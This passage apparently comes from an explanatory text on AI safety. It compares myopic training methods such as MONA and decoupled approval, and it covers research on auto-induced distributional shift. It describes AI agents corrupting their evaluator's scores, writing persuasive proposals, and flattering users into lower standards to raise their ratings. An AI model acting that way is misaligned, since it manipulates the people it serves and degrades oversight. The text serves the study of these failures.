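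Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour, because a language model may already have goals from its earlier training. If one of those goals concerns its grader, the model could plan over many steps to pursue it, even though MONA never rewards it for doing so.

| Method | Influence it makes unprofitable | Assumption | Remaining opening | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | Changing the overseer by carrying out an action | The overseer can judge what the agent proposes | Proposals that sway whoever reads them | Argument |
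| Decoupled approval | Corrupting the score of the action just taken | Corruption shifts all scores equally | Self-aggrandizing actions and persuasive proposals | Proof, and simulations with an artificial evaluator |
| Boxed myopic agent | Gaining power outside the room | The room stays sealed, and modelling the outside takes more memory | Anything done to the operator during the episode | Proof for an idealized learner |
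| MONA | Preparing the evaluator or the world for later steps | Approval does not depend on results | Tricks within one step | Two tasks with a language model and one gridworld |

Decoupled approval and MONA combine fairly naturally because both already optimize approval one step at a time. An agent trained with both would gain little from corrupting its current or later scores, but a misleading market study would still receive its score of 8.4.

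### Incentives that return through an outer loop

All the short-sighted methods can fail if a second process selects among the agents they produce. David Krueger and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, such as a change in its users.

Their main example is population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. In the inner loop, each learner improves by its own rule, which may look only one step ahead. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares the learners' performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.

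Suppose ten agents each write market studies for a different bakery owner, and the inner loop rewards each study separately. One agent happens to praise bold decisions. The praise doesn't raise that day's reward, so the inner loop neither strengthens nor removes it. Over three months, the praise makes that owner easier to please, and the average rating she gives rises from 4.1 to 4.4 stars. The outer loop compares only average ratings, so it copies this agent. After enough rounds, most of the agents flatter their owners into lower standards, although no single update rewarded them for it.

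Krueger and colleagues built simple tests for this effect and found that adding an outer loop could lead learners to change their future inputs for later gain. As a remedy, they rotated the learners among environments, so that if one learner made a set of users easier to please, a different learner would usually get the benefit. The bakery owners would get a different agent every month. This would protect their standards to some extent, but no agent would get to know any of their businesses well.

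Developers can create an outer loop without any special algorithm. If a company runs several versions of an assistant for weeks and keeps the one whose users give the highest ratings, it rewards whatever that version did to its users during those weeks.
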